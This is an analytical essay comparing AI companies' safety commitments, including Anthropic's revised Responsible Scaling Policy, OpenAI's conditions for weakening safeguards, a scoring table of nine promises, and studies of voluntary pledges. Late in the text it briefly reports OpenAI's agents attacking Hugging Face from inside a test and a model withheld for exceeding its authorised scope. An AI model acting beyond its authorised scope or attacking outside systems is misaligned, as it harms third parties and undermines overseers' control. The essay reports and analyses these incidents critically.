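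The pledge had always included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

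The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Most of the more demanding measures are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

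- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

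Most people worry about the situation between these two, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic does not promise any delay in that situation. It would have to explain its reasoning in a published Risk Report. If comparisons with rivals played a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve that report.

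This may already matter, because a METR researcher thought in late 2026 that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The old policy would then have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards or pause, unless it used the exit. The new one requires it to pursue goals, such as keeping central logs of all critical development work, and to report on the risks.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. As evidence, thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who once rebuked a critic for suggesting that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. However, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the footnotes disclosed this.

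Anthropic promised a specific action but made the promise fairly easy to withdraw. Williams and Freund write that the company also failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

They nevertheless came to support the change after a "rather negative" first reaction. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use its exit clause when the time came, or drop the pledge openly. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on an exit clause has a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger is small, even when it isn't. thezvi agrees that announcing the change was more honest than quietly breaking the pledge later, but thinks the company should still lose trust for it. That seems right, because if a company could drop its promises without losing trust whenever it had good reasons, nobody would have grounds to rely on the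 next one.

thezvi goes too far, though, in concluding that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone with a calendar can check that. It has also promised a third-party review of its procedures roughly once a year. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Nothing in the policy had obliged it to do so.

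The safety goals in Anthropic's new "Frontier Safety Roadmap" are weaker because the company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. By April it had met two. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than finishing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

A precise promise makes it easier to tell when a company has broken it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The delay was harmless, but the company could find and report it only because it had promised to test every three months. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that a short one led to rushed work.

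### What OpenAI may do if a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
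- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

These conditions are better than critics sometimes admit. If two companies both followed them, neither could start a cycle of weakening protections, since each may weaken its own only after the other has released something less safe. Public acknowledgement also gives outsiders a chance to object.

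However, one company that follows no such rule is enough to start the process. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can be "more protective" with very few of its own. The condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself, also gets easier to meet as the rival's model gets more dangerous, because OpenAI's own release adds less risk when anyone can already use a dangerous model.

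Another part of the framework may let OpenAI avoid the announcement. When the SAG decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision about safeguards, and OpenAI does not clearly promise to tell the public when that happens.

### Nine promises compared

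The table scores each promise by its wording when the company or legislature adopted it. Under "cost", "partly" means the company risks its reputation but faces no penalty.

| Promise | Definite act | Date or trigger | Little discretion | Outside check | Published proof | Cost for breach | Hard to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety drills (2023) | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
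| OpenAI's audits (2023) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's outside tests (2025) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (until 2026) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's promise to delay if it leads (2026) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI's conditions for weakening safeguards (2025) | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
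| OpenAI's "employee-like access" (2026) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| White House accord (2026) | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Illinois's yearly audit (from 2028) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. The access promise gets a "yes" for outside checks because the assessors know what access they received, and some may publish what access OpenAI refused. The drill promise gets a "no" for cost because outsiders had no way to learn that OpenAI had skipped a drill, so skipping it did not put even the company's reputation at risk.

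Illinois does best by a wide margin, but its row covers only the duty to have an audit. Much of what the auditor checks is in the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite. Companies can also decide which document the law applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its own. The more ambitious promises in their voluntary policies may therefore fall outside the laws that penalise developers for breaking their frameworks, though a company that lied about keeping those promises could still be sued for deceiving the public.

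### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary White House commitments, on subjects such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what each company had publicly disclosed.

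OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding poor security. A company has decent reasons not to publish the details of its security, but it could publish that a competent outsider had inspected it. The low scores suggest that few companies had done even that.

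**The Seoul commitments** of May 2024 are easier to check, because one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several met the deadline. But in July 2026, 17 months after it passed, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

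The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. So the signatories have a better record on publishing a document than on accepting limits that might stop a launch.

Companies' own progress reports do little to show whether a commitment is real. A few days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update saying it "remains committed to fulfilling" its promises from earlier summits, and cited its 2023 framework as part of the evidence. About ten weeks later, it replaced that framework and dropped the drills.

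**The AI Safety Index** covers a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, the institute used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered, to collect evidence on each company under 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

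The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, and at least one reviewer leads an organisation that campaigns for regulation. The reviewers may well be harsher than average, but that would not explain why they rank one company above another.

Every study of this kind depends on what companies disclose. If two developers guard their models equally well and only one writes about it, that one gets the better score. Companies also get credit for good procedures that their staff ignore when busy. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had just come first in the index for risk assessment, but nobody could have learned from public documents that it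 was not monitoring all such tests.

Vague promises cause a different problem, because the researcher has to decide what would count as keeping them. The same conduct makes a company look dishonest under a strict standard and reliable under a lenient one.

### The case for flexible promises

Developers have two serious arguments for keeping their promises loose.

The science behind danger thresholds is immature. Anthropic (2026) explained that its own thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. A company that ties a pause to such a threshold may pause unnecessarily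 or fail to pause when it should.

Rigid promises can also distort the evidence. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a strong incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a ruinously expensive duty. If the company withholds the declaration, the public gets a false picture of the danger.

The other argument, made by Anthropic, is that if a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Some protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised this level of security now could not deliver it, so the promise would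 not protect anyone.

These arguments justify changing a promise when circumstances change. They don't justify letting the company decide alone, on the day, whether circumstances have changed. A developer could keep most of the flexibility and still accept limits on how it uses it:

- It can tighten a rule immediately, but a weaker rule takes effect only after, say, 90 days' notice.
- It publishes its reasons together with the old and new wording.
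- An outside reviewer with access to the confidential evidence publishes an opinion before the change takes effect.
- A model that has already reached a threshold stays under the old rule.

No developer or law in the table goes this far. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. In Illinois, a developer will have up to 30 days after a material change to publish it. In both cases, outsiders may learn about a weaker rule only once it applies.

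Notice and review may lead a company to write a weaker rule in the first place, because it expects trouble if it loosens the rule later. That would be a loss, but perhaps a small one, since a modest promise the company keeps during a launch week is worth more than a bold one it drops.

A company can make definite promises even when the science is uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that its new model was safe from biological misuse, so it introduced stronger safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. A company can turn that into a rule that works even when test results are ambiguous: "If we cannot rule out the capability, we apply the safeguard." Because the company may be tempted not to declare that a threshold has been reached, it could let an outsider make that declaration.

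Competition is harder to address, and conditional promises are a reasonable response to it. If a company promises to stop only if its rivals stop, it doesn't have to sacrifice itself. But if every company waits for the others, they can all make this promise sincerely and carry on. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them offered to move first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A conditional promise becomes useful once outsiders can tell whether the condition holds. For Anthropic's promises, somebody would need to examine its rivals' models and safeguards as well as its own.

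### When a company acts without having promised

A company can also earn trust by voluntarily doing something expensive. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was still holding it back in November.

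Withholding the model is evidence that OpenAI is careful, because a careless company would have been less likely to do it. To use invented figures again, suppose people think OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful company would withhold such a model 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. After hearing the news, they should raise their probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 80%. They should not change it at all after a press release about the importance of safety if both kinds of company would issue one.

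But OpenAI made this decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, with regulators and journalists watching. Under that pressure, even a careless company might hold back a misbehaving model 60% of the time, in which case the probability should rise only to 57%. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and accesses systems they never asked it to touch.

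Withholding a model that customers would have loved and that endangered only other people would be much stronger evidence of a real commitment, especially in a quiet year. It would also matter whether the company stopped using the model internally, because a company that keeps it for research gives up less and leaves some of the danger in place.

A company that makes a sacrifice once isn't bound to make one again. Withholding this model doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying the next one. But several such sacrifices would form a record, which is harder to fake than a policy.

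Some sceptics have said in advance what would persuade them. In the article on Anthropic's new policy, thezvi promised to admit publicly to being wrong if the company ever pauses "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Anthropic's pause in August 2026 probably doesn't meet that standard, because it lasted several weeks and covered only the company's higher-risk training environments.
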